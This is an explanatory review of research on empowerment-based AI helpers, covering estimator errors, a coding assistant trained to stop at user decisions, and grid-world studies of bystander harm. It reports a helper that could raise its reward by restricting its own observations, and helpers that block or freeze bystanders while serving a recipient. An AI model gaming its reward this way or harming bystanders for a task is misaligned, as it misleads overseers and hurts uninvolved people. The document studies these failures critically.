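ESR also assumes that the person and the helper have the same view of the state. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might exploit this to raise its reward. Suppose a person turns left when a sign is green and right when it is red. A helper that looks at the sign can predict every turn, so the turn adds no information about where the person goes, and the reward is zero. If the helper looks away from the sign, the turns appear to vary freely and the reward rises to 1 bit, even though the helper has done nothing for the person.

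Another limitation is that the helper learns by trial and error with the person present. In the cooking simulation, it can wander about for thousands of games while it learns, but a patient couldn't put up with that from a new care robot. The experiments included no real people, and the paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently from the simulated ones.

### Abilities missing from the record

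As in the plus-shaped grid, a helper that maximises effective empowerment can block routes the person never takes. Suppose someone breaks a leg and uses the lift throughout the helper's training. The helper can then stack crates on the stairs without reducing its reward. Its estimate is correct for the person's behaviour during training, but it becomes wrong when the leg heals.

The first predictor's training data never pair the action "climb the stairs" with this staircase. The counts that Franzmeyer and colleagues used would therefore give a probability of zero for reaching the next floor by the stairs. A neural network still gives a score, but the score depends on which inputs the network treats as similar, and nothing in the training corrects it. The score may be about right if the network treats the stairs like a ramp the person often used, but it will be too low if the network treats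 them like a wall.

As with the locked garden door, further training may not help for a long time, because the helper must happen to move the crates when the person wants to go up. If it moves them on 1% of visits and the person tries the stairs on 10%, both happen on average once in a thousand visits.

An action that the person rarely takes adds little more to the score than one they never take. If they take it 1% of the time and it leads to a place no other action reaches, it adds at most 0.08 bits to the mutual information for that step. In one of the games Song and colleagues used, even the best method they tested typically made a larger error than that, which could hide everything a rarely used staircase contributes to the score.

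### Places the helper knows poorly

A helper's model can also be uncertain about a whole room. Salge and colleagues found that uncertainty in the model lowers the estimated empowerment of a state, which could lead a helper to keep people away from places it hasn't seen much of.

The formula for Gaussian noise, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+P/N)$, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a person's actions in a new room produce a variance of $P = 1$ and the real noise variance is $N = 0.1$, so their true empowerment is 1.73 bits. The helper has watched one visit, and its uncertainty about the outcomes adds 1 to the noise variance in its model, so it calculates 0.47 bits. In a familiar room, $P$ is 0.3 and $N$ is 0.1, which gives 1 bit. The helper therefore chooses the familiar room, and the person loses 0.73 bits of empowerment.

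If the added uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the number of visits, five visits are enough for the new room to score higher than the familiar one. But a helper that steers the person towards the familiar room prevents those visits, so its low estimate for the new room can last indefinitely. Scoring each plausible model separately, as in the two-button example, would avoid treating the helper's uncertainty as if it were the person's.

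Jung, Polani and Stone's agent, which learned its model while acting on it, had an easier problem than a helper does. Salge and colleagues explain that such an agent needs an accurate model only near the path it takes. It could swing a pendulum upright without learning the dynamics everywhere, because its own movements supplied the data it needed. A helper compares places the person might go, and may have to choose before the person has been to any of them.

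Sparse data can raise the estimate instead of lowering it. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and each sets the brightness to one of ten levels at random. The true mutual information between button and brightness is zero. If someone has pressed each button once, there is a 90% chance that the two levels differ, which makes it look as if each button sets its own level. The estimate is 1 bit in that case and 0.9 bits on average. After 100 presses, the average error is about 0.06 bits, according to a standard approximation.

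Salge and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that divide a continuous range into small intervals. If almost every interval contains at most one observation, every action seems to have a unique effect, and empowerment reaches its maximum in every state. Wide intervals cause different errors. If a program rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that can move by 0.2 appears to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, because it can cross a rounding boundary only from 1.5.

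When there is little data about a room, a cautious probabilistic model can therefore underestimate the person's influence there, while raw counts can overestimate it. A helper that compares rooms has to account for which error its estimator makes.

### Recent estimators and how researchers checked them

Some newer methods estimate the most influence an agent could have without requiring a ready-made simulator. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, measure this influence by the number of distinguishable skills an agent can learn, where a skill is a sequence of actions the agent fixes in advance. Their method predicts a short numerical summary of where each sequence leads rather than the full observation. It rewards a set of skills for using many different action sequences and subtracts a penalty when different sequences end in the same state.

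This matters most when the surroundings are random. In one test, the agent could move itself and an object, and after each action it landed in the same position in one of four rooms chosen at random. The new method found skills worth 8.6 nats, or about 5,400 distinguishable skills. An older method found 8.7 nats when given the true simulator, but only 1.8 nats, or about six skills, when it had to learn a full simulator. In a car task without randomness, the older method did almost as well with a learned simulator (6.0 nats) as with the true one (6.1 nats).

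The simulator-based method used for comparison also gives only estimates. In a simpler version of the four-room test, the new method estimated 6.5 nats and the older one 5.1, even though the older one used the true simulator. Both figures are meant to be lower bounds on the same maximum. If both are valid, the older method underestimated that maximum by at least 1.4 nats, or about 2 bits.

Levy and colleagues say that their method may measure only short-term empowerment, because an agent can't adjust a fixed sequence of actions when something unexpected happens. The method also learns by having the agent carry out its skills, but a helper can't ask a person to try thousands of action sequences to find out what they can do.

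Learning from existing recordings would avoid this. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate an agent's maximum empowerment from a fixed set of recorded steps. Their program searches for 50 skills that lead to later states that are as easy to tell apart as possible. It learns where each skill leads by chaining single steps, so it can evaluate a route that no agent ever followed from start to finish. If the recordings show someone walking from the hall to the kitchen one day and from the kitchen to the garden another day, such a method could work out that they can get from the hall to the garden.

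This removes one restriction of ESR, which measures influence only under the behaviour in its data. The method still depends on recorded actions, and a term in it pulls the skills towards those actions because the networks' predictions are unreliable far from the data. The weight on this term strongly affects the estimates. Garg and colleagues tested several weights with a simulated four-legged robot and a ball. At a suitable weight, estimated empowerment peaked around the ball, where the robot could dribble, kick or walk away. At ten times that weight, the estimate dropped at the ball instead.

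The hole appeared because the recordings near the ball mostly showed one behaviour, dribbling. The heavy weight on matching the data made every skill dribble, so the skills could not be told apart. A helper using such an estimate would conclude that a person has the least influence where they have the most, just because they always do the same thing there. With recordings of more varied behaviour near the ball, a much wider range of weights worked.

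Garg and colleagues couldn't compare their estimates with true values, which are intractable to compute in continuous environments, so they checked whether the maps looked right. Estimated empowerment was high at the junctions of a maze, low in its dead ends, and very low at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. Such a check can reveal a hole at the ball, but it is weaker when the right answer isn't obvious. For instance, the estimate fell when a robot arm lifted a block. They explain that the arm has to keep its gripper closed to hold the block, which leaves it fewer options. This explanation is reasonable, but a rise would have been easy to explain too.

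The estimates were also tested indirectly, as a guide for exploration in nine combinations of task and recordings. Agents learned faster or performed better in five of them and about as well as before in the other four. This shows that the estimates are useful for exploration, but they could still rank two options in the wrong order.

For comparison, they adapted the method of Song and colleagues, which, like ESR, trains one predictor with the action and one without it. Song and colleagues had checked the method against exact values in their small text games, but on the fixed recordings of mazes and robots it produced noisy maps that captured only the broad trends. Two of the other three adapted methods failed more visibly. One gave nearly every state the highest possible score, and the other produced estimates with virtually no upper limit.

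All of these tests concerned an agent's own empowerment. The researchers could choose the weight for the robot and the ball because they knew the map should peak at the ball. Someone tuning a helper on recordings of a person would need similar knowledge about that person, for example from asking them to demonstrate a few things they can do but rarely need to.

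## A coding assistant that predicts what its user would type

A helper in a code editor can read exactly what a person typed and how it changed the program, so it doesn't have to infer actions from a camera or learn what each action does. But it still has to estimate what the person would type next. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants using such an estimate. A language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, scores how predictable a stretch of code is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

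The method, called Empower, is a response to a common complaint about coding assistants. A long suggestion starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, and the programmer who accepted it has to find and fix the faulty code.

### Choosing where to stop

The training material consists of existing programs. For each one, the method picks a random point and treats the code before it as the current state. It then goes through what the author wrote next, one token at a time. A token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word. If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code so far and $\hat\pi$ is the scoring model's probability, the method keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

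$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

The left side is the continuation's total surprise in bits, and $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and no more. Nobody has to rate suggestions, because Ellis and colleagues assume that people would accept text they wrote themselves.

Suppose a teacher is writing a function that counts how many pupils passed a test. The code so far ends with `for s`, and the teacher's next tokens are `in scores: if s >= 50`. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

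| Next token | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `scores` | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `if` | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| `s` | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| `>=` | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| `50` | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.70 |

With $\eta = 0.32$, the value used in the main simulations, the continuation must have a probability above 80%, so the training example ends after `if s` and the teacher chooses the comparison and the pass mark. With $\eta = 4$, the value used in the study with people, the probability only has to be above 6.25%. The example then includes the pass mark, so the assistant learns to fill one in.

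Surprise adds up across tokens, so the threshold limits the length of a suggestion even where the user has nothing to decide. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an $\eta$ of 0.32 allows 22 tokens.

### Why predictable text counts as low influence

Ellis and colleagues start from effective empowerment, here the mutual information between the programmer's next token $A$ and the later text $L$. Given the code so far,

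$$I(A;L) = H(A) - H(A \mid L) \le H(A).$$

A token that is easy to predict has low entropy, so typing it can give the programmer little influence over the later text. The method estimates this entropy from the surprise of the one token the programmer actually wrote.

If the later text still contains the token, it shows which one the programmer chose, so $H(A \mid L)$ is zero and influence over the text equals the entropy. But this doesn't measure influence over what the program does. Choosing between `s` and `x` as a variable name can carry as many bits as choosing between `>=` and `>`, though only the second choice changes who passes.

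When the assistant completes the predictable part, each action the programmer still takes has more influence. In the example, the teacher would type seven tokens with a total surprise of 2.70 bits, or 0.39 bits each. If the assistant writes the first five, the teacher types only two, which average 1.24 bits each. The teacher makes the same decisions with less typing, although accepting the suggestion takes a keystroke.

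The scoring model replaces the dynamics model that other helpers use. The effect of typing a token is known, so only the estimate of what this user would write can be wrong. Ellis and colleagues use the untrained version of the assistant as the scoring model and give it only the code so far, not the problem the code is meant to solve. This restriction matters because a programmer with a fixed goal may have almost no choices left. If the model were given "count the scores of at least 50", `>= 50` would be predictable, and the assistant would learn to write it instead of leaving the decision to the user.

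### Tests with simulated programmers

In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 competition problems, each with one solution written by the model that later played the programmer. They tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests.

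The experiments compared Empower with untrained assistants, with and without a cap on suggestion length, and with assistants trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens, whatever those were. Some comparisons also included an assistant trained on completions of random length. The table shows the share of problems solved and of suggestions accepted.

| Programmer | Assistant | Solved: Empower | Solved: best alternative | Accepted: Empower | Accepted: untrained, 10-token cap |
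|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Programmers solved the most problems with Empower in all six comparisons, though its 2-point lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard error. The Llama programmer accepted fewer of Empower's suggestions than of the untrained assistant's short ones, but still solved more problems with Empower, so acceptance alone is a poor measure of help.

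For this reason, Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that is zero for a failed program and $0.999^{\,0.1R + 0.5W}$ for a correct one, where $R$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and $W$ the number the programmer wrote. A correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200. Empower also had the highest score in every row.

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% in the success rate over an assistant with ordinary training. The detailed results give smaller averages, from 88% to 117%, depending on the programmer and on whether the comparison is with the 10-token or 20-token version. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

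Two features of the setup may have favoured Empower. The simulated programmer could not change earlier code, so writing too much did more harm than it would with a person, who could delete a wrong decision after accepting it. The training solutions were also unfiltered, and some presumably contained mistakes. A mistake is often surprising, so the threshold would tend to end an example before it, while a fixed length of 20 tokens would include it. With the Llama programmer, the untrained Llama assistant solved 17.0% and the version trained on 20-token stretches only 9.7%, which suggests that ordinary training on these solutions did harm. Some of Empower's lead may therefore come from avoiding bad examples rather than from leaving decisions to the programmer.

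None of the comparisons had the programmer work alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

### Tests with people

Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each got one of two Python problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on it for up to 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Empower with $\eta = 4$, and the other was an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. The assistants came in random order, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

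| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 | not given |
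| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | not given |

The preference is fairly clear for such a small sample. It corresponds to 14 of the 18 people, and the $p$-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.03. Seventeen of the 18 also said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

The deletion figures are harder to interpret because Empower's suggestions were about half as long, which left less to delete. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, people deleted 22% with Empower and 16% with the other assistant, though this comparison is rough because the accepted suggestions may have differed in length from the average. The study did not include an assistant trained to write equally short suggestions regardless of predictability, which would have separated the effect of length from that of predictability. Ellis and colleagues give no figures for how quickly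 or how often people solved the problems with either assistant.

This study also did not test an assistant that reliably stops at decisions. An $\eta$ of 4 lets a training example continue through three 50/50 choices, which add 1 bit each. People may like a looser threshold than the simulated programmer needed because they can delete what they don't want.

### When the scoring model is wrong

If the scoring model is too confident, the assistant's suggestions continue past a point where the user has a choice to make. Suppose 60% of authors in the teacher's position write `>=` and 40% write `>`, but the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.95. With $\eta = 0.32$, the total surprise after `>=` is 0.30 bits instead of 0.96, so examples by authors who wrote `>=` include the operator. For those who wrote `>`, the total surprise is about 4.5 bits, so the example ends before the operator. The assistant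 therefore learns to suggest `>=` or stop, but never to suggest `>`. A teacher who wants `>` may accept the wrong operator without noticing, because the results differ only for pupils who scored exactly 50.

If the model is too unsure, the assistant leaves routine work to the user. Lowering the probability of `scores` from 0.97 to 0.75 ends the example after `in`. Small errors also add up over a long stretch. If the model gives routine tokens a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the assistant learns to stop after 4 tokens instead of 22.

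A designer can correct some of this by adjusting the threshold. If the model doubles the surprise of every token, doubling $\eta$ restores the original stopping points. But no single threshold works if the model is too confident about operators and too unsure about variable names.

Users with unusual habits can run into both errors. For example, a teacher might always write `>`. The operator isn't a decision for this teacher, so the ideal assistant would write it for them. An assistant trained on other people's programs with the overconfident scoring model suggests `>=`. Retraining it on the teacher's own programs wouldn't be enough if the scoring model stayed the same. That model would still give `>` a probability of 0.05, so every training example would end before the operator, and the teacher would have to keep typing it.

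The average surprise of a user's text shows why. If $\pi_H$ is the user's true policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \hat\pi(A)\big] = H(A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the user's and is never negative. On average, a wrong model therefore makes a user's own text look less predictable than it is. For the teacher who always writes `>`, the true entropy is zero and the average surprise is 4.3 bits. The threshold applies to each example separately, though, so individual examples can still run past a real decision.

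These effects follow from the algorithm, but Ellis and colleagues did not measure them. They didn't add errors to the scoring model or compare users by how closely their habits matched it. Their closest measure of the assistant writing too much is the number of characters deleted, but people also delete code for other reasons. Their only measure of the assistant stopping too early is the number of tokens the simulated programmer wrote, which includes tokens for decisions the assistant was right to leave to the programmer. They note that code outside programming competitions differs in style and may need a more robust estimator.

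Earlier evidence also suggests that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to what programmers want to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested a code-completion tool with 30 programmers and found no benefit from highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability under the model. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit, however, led to faster work and more targeted edits. Although the experiment did not test when an assistant should stop, a record of past edits might give Empower a better stopping rule than token probabilities alone.

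### The influence of language-model agents

Song and colleagues measured how much influence language models have when they act as agents themselves. In text games, they checked the method's estimates against values calculated by counting how often each later state followed each action. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the game states.

For real websites, where such counts aren't available, they compared the estimates with how well the agents did their tasks. Across 16 combinations of model and website, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.39 with reward. Simpler measures, including the entropy of the agent's actions, had correlations of −0.04 to 0.16. This is some evidence against Empower's treatment of unpredictable actions as influential, although agents that browse websites may differ from people who write code.

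Mutual information can also be misleading. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, smaller models invented invalid commands and received various error messages. They scored higher on estimated empowerment than a larger model because their actions affected which message came next, but almost none of the models completed many tasks.

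## Helping one person when the model of a bystander is wrong

The coding assistants worked on programs that nobody else was editing. In a shared building, the effects of a person's actions also depend on where other people go. Someone who steps towards a doorway stays put if another person gets there first. To estimate the recipient's influence, a helper therefore has to predict what bystanders will do, even if it has no reason to help them.

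*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. In the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+P/N)$, the other agents add variance $M$, which raises the noise from $N$ to $N+M$. With $P = 3$ and $N = 1$, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment, and neighbours who add $M = 2$ reduce this to 0.5 bits.

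The value of $M$ depends on what the helper assumes the neighbours will do. The paper assumes that each agent varies its actions to maximise its own empowerment, given how the others vary theirs. Commuters don't behave like that, so a helper that relied on this assumption could misjudge how much they will obstruct the recipient.

*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) explains that many robots that move through crowds predict where pedestrians will walk and then plan a path around those predictions, assuming that the robot's own movements don't affect anyone. But pedestrians make room, and a robot that ignores this can conclude that every path is unsafe and stand still. A helper with the same model would underestimate how easily the recipient can move through busy corridors, and might steer the recipient away from them.

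### Measuring what the bystander loses

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander while a helper works for someone else. They first posted the paper in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers* and later revised it. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, has grid worlds with a recipient, a bystander and a helper. The recipient and the bystander each walk to a goal cell, earn one point on arrival and then get a new goal at random. Boxes can block their way, and the helper can move the boxes. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so the scoring doesn't make them rivals.

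The helper sees neither person's goal. It learns to maximise the recipient's effective empowerment, added up over the episode, while the recipient and the bystander keep to fixed policies. The paper defines effective empowerment for a person's next $H$ actions and the state that follows them. Let $J_i(\pi_A)$ be the expected sum of person $i$'s effective empowerment over the episode under the helper's policy $\pi_A$, with less weight on later steps. The bystander disempowerment that the helper causes is

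$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference helper in the same world, here one that acts at random. The helper disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Yang and colleagues chose a measure of influence because measures of which states remain reachable can miss this kind of harm. If a helper carried the bystander from room to room on its own schedule, every room would remain reachable, but the bystander's actions would no longer determine which room they were in.

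Whether a helper counts as harming the bystander depends on the reference helper it is compared with. Suppose a box shuts the bystander in, and the reference helper, which acts at random, moves the box half the time. A helper that stays busy at the other end of the building and never touches the bystander still counts as disempowering them, because the random helper would sometimes have freed them.

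### When small trade-offs add up

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which a helper disempowers the bystander. They call a helper's action a trade-off if, compared with the reference helper, it raises the recipient's present and future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both above zero. Then they calculate how much more often the learned helper picks such actions:

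$$\eta = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(\mathcal{H}(s)\mid s) - \pi_A^{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H}(s)\mid s)\big]_+,$$

where $\mathcal{H}(s)$ is the set of trade-off actions in state $s$, $d(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to that state, and the $+$ means that negative differences count as zero. If the bystander gains at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ from everything else, the theorem states that

$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0.$$

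In words, the bystander ends up worse off if the losses from trade-offs exceed the gains from all other actions.

Adding up the losses is a problem because the loss for each action already includes everything that happens afterwards, so a harm at the end of a sequence can count again at every step that leads to it. In a constructed example without discounting, the helper first decides whether to let the bystander out of a locked room. If it doesn't, the bystander gets 0 bits in total. If it does, ten steps follow, and at each one the helper can stop or carry on. Stopping gives the bystander 4 bits and the recipient nothing. Carrying on to the end gives the bystander 3 bits and the recipient 1 bit.

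The learned helper always opens the room and carries on, so the bystander gets 3 bits. The random helper opens the room half the time and almost always stops at some point, so the bystander gets about 2 bits on average and is better off with the learned helper. Yet carrying on counts as a loss of at least 0.5 bits at each of the ten steps, and the learned helper's probability of carrying on is 0.5 higher each time, so $\eta\,\delta_B = 5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The gains from all other actions come to less than 2 bits, so the condition holds even though $D_B$ is negative. The theorem therefore needs a way to count each loss only once. It is mainly useful for showing where to look for harm, namely at actions that help one person and hurt the other.

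### Four kinds of helper

Yang and colleagues tested helpers with four levels of capability. They illustrate each with a layout designed by hand.

| Helper | What it can do | Harm to the bystander in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It pushes a box that shuts the bystander in a hallway and never pulls it back |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It does about as much harm while helping the recipient less, and some pushes are irreversible |
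| Move Any | Move any box to a neighbouring free cell, without a body of its own | It reduces the bystander's influence through the boxes alone |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and stop the bystander from moving for four steps | It freezes the bystander more and more often as training goes on |

Examples designed by hand can exaggerate a problem. The earlier examples contained a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time, and the recipient started trapped in a corner. The revised paper therefore also uses 400 generated five-by-five layouts and a horizon of three steps. It compares helpers that maximise the recipient's empowerment with helpers trained under a goal-inference objective. The goal-inference helpers observe the recipient's goal, so they don't have to infer it.

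Across all capabilities and objectives, the helper that can freeze people had both the lowest and the highest rate of disempowering the bystander. It disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts when it maximised empowerment and in 96% when it worked towards the recipient's goal. With 400 layouts, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. These rates only count layouts, so they don't measure how much influence each bystander lost.

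A more capable helper did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that, with the right objective, a helper could do more for the recipient while harming others less. The 27% may be weak evidence for this, since the helper may have spared the bystander only because its model of the bystander was wrong.

### A bystander who moves at random

The written definition of empowerment uses the policies people actually follow, but the program that estimates it simulates rollouts in which everyone, apparently including the helper, moves at random. It then measures how much information the agent's first action gives about the state three steps later. In the actual game, the bystander plans a path to a goal instead of moving at random.

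Using only the first action makes the scores much smaller. If someone in a long corridor steps left or right at random three times, the whole sequence of steps determines where they end up, and the mutual information between the two is 1.81 bits. The mutual information between the first step alone and the final position is only 0.31 bits, because the person's own second and third steps count as noise.

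Simulating an agent's own actions at random does have an advantage: the measure then reflects what a bystander could do, so freezing them lowers it. The written definition gives a bystander with a fixed plan, such as the person in the plus-shaped grid who always steps north, an effective empowerment of zero, so freezing them would not lower it.

The same assumption works less well for predicting whether the bystander will be in the recipient's way. Suppose the bystander is in a corridor, three cells from a doorway that the recipient needs. A bystander who steps left or right at random has a one in eight chance of reaching the doorway in three steps, while one who is heading for it will always reach it in three.

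### Does this explain the missing freezes?

Yang and colleagues suggest that modeling the bystander as random removes the empowerment helper's reason to use the freeze. In the helper's simulations, the bystander wanders and seldom blocks the recipient for long, so stopping them adds little to the recipient's score. The helper with the goal objective learns from what happens in the game, where a bystander who takes the doorway first can make the recipient lose points, so freezing that bystander is worthwhile.

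This hypothesis is plausible, but the two helpers differ in more than their model of the bystander. One knows the recipient's destination and earns its reward when the recipient reaches it. The other looks only three steps ahead from each state, and a bystander four or more cells from the doorway can't block it within those steps, even if they walk straight toward it, so the short horizon alone could make freezing look useless.

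The hand-designed example also complicates the explanation. In it, the helper learned to freeze the bystander from the empowerment objective alone, and the recipient's empowerment rose as the helper used the freeze more. If random rollouts supplied the scores in that experiment too, modeling the bystander as random doesn't always remove the incentive to freeze them, because a bystander who moves at random can still get in the recipient's way.

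The 27% rate may be low partly because the reference helper, which acts at random, sometimes freezes the bystander. Suppose it has 18 actions, made up of 16 box moves (four boxes, four directions), a freeze and doing nothing. Each freeze lasts four steps, so the bystander would be frozen $1-(17/18)^4$, or about 20%, of the time. A learned helper that never used the freeze would leave the bystander free to move during that time, and this gain could outweigh the harm it did by moving boxes.

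A direct test would keep the empowerment objective, the layouts and the horizon, and change only how the helper simulates the bystander. One version of the helper would simulate random moves, and another would use the bystander's real path planner. If the explanation is right, the second version should freeze the bystander more often. The experimenters should count freezes as well as disempowered layouts, and include a helper that does nothing as a reference. They could also run the test in reverse by training the helper with the goal objective next to a bystander who moves at random. That helper should freeze the bystander less often than it did before.

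### When the same assumption does harm

The random model can also make a helper harm a bystander it would otherwise have left alone. In an example constructed for this reference, the recipient stands on one side of a doorway and can go through or stay. The bystander stands on the other side and can step in four directions or stay. One of those steps leads into the doorway, and if both people try to enter it, the bystander gets there first. The horizon is one step, and the helper can freeze the bystander in place.

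If the bystander moves at random, they take the doorway with probability 0.2. The recipient's attempt to go through then succeeds 80% of the time, which gives them 0.62 bits of empowerment. Freezing the bystander makes the doorway reliable and raises this to 1 bit, so the helper calculates a gain of 0.38 bits. The true gain depends on where the bystander is going.

| The bystander is really heading | Calculated gain for the recipient (bits) | True gain for the recipient (bits) | Empowerment the bystander loses (bits) |
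|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the doorway | 0.38 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Into the doorway | 0.38 | 1 | 2.32 |

Suppose the helper could instead move a crate, which would give the recipient an extra 0.2 bits. A helper using the random model freezes the bystander, because the model predicts a larger gain of 0.38 bits. If the bystander was about to walk away, freezing them doesn't help the recipient, who misses out on the 0.2 bits, and the bystander loses all their influence while frozen. A helper with an exact model would have moved the crate.

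Now suppose moving the crate is worth 0.5 bits. The helper with the random model always moves the crate. If the bystander is heading into the doorway, a helper with an exact model freezes the bystander instead, because that is worth 1 bit. Yang and colleagues propose that the same thing happens in the generated layouts, where the wrong model protects the bystander but the recipient gets less help than they could have had.

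A random model therefore puts the bystander at risk when it exaggerates how much they will be in the way. Understating this protects them, but a designer can't count on the model erring that way, because people in a corridor are often just passing through, and a model in which they mill about can make them look like lasting obstacles.

### Harm from an exact model

In the second row of the table, an exact model gives the helper a stronger reason to freeze the bystander, because doing so actually gains the recipient one bit and the objective does not include the bystander's loss of 2.32 bits. Better predictions can't prevent this kind of harm and may increase it.

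The hallway example shows that a helper can harm a bystander even when the recipient gains nothing from the harm. The helper moved a box out of the recipient's way and blocked the bystander's exit with it, although stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the recipient just as much. An objective that leaves out the bystander gives the helper no reason to choose the harmless action when both are equally good for the recipient, or to pull the box back afterwards.

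*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simulates a larger case, a flock of 100 agents in which 99 try to increase the empowerment of one leader, measured as control over its own heading. The helpers use the simulation's own equations of motion and approximate only the empowerment calculation. The leader's empowerment rises, and the leader moves against the rest of the flock. The other 99 line up with one another and, as the paper describes it, give up their own freedom of direction so that the leader can differ from the group. In a building, bystanders who had not agreed to help would lose freedom instead of the helpers.

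The rates from Disempower-Grid combine harm from the wrong model with harm from the objective. Running the same layouts with the bystander's real policy in the simulation would help to separate them. Harm that disappeared would come from the random model, while harm that remained would have another cause, such as the objective or the short horizon. Harm might also appear in layouts that had none before, and comparing only the overall rates could hide this, so the comparison has to be layout by layout.

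### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to have the helper maximise the sum of the recipient's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective with the helper that can push and pull boxes. They made 110 variations of one layout by moving only the goals and a key. A helper that maximised only the recipient's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the helper couldn't block the hallway with the box because a goal was there.

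In those 106 layouts, the joint objective greatly reduced the harm and mostly returned the bystander's empowerment to its level with a random helper. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. An appendix gives 51 layouts (48%) with an increase and 55 in which the helper still disempowered the bystander. The two accounts seem to have swapped the groups, but the changes are small either way. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was 2.08% above the level with a random helper. Elsewhere it was 0.59% below that level, a difference that was not significant.

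Across the 106 layouts, the recipient earned significantly fewer points with this helper than with one that worked only for them, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original layout, both still did better than with a random helper. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the helper is for. For example, someone who buys a care robot may not want it to divide its attention equally between them and every visitor.

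The joint objective also requires the helper to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues point out may be unrealistic when there are several bystanders. A helper can learn about the recipient over months, but it may see a visitor only once. Including the visitor in the objective protects the abilities in the helper's model, which may not be the ones the visitor has. If the helper wrongly assumes that the visitor can climb steps, it can leave them with only a stepped exit and calculate that they have lost no empowerment.

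A plain sum has another weakness, which is that a large gain for one person can outweigh the total loss of another's influence. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different way to combine people's power. They include everyone in the objective and calculate

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s individual power, the measure of goal attainment described earlier, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective protects those with little power.

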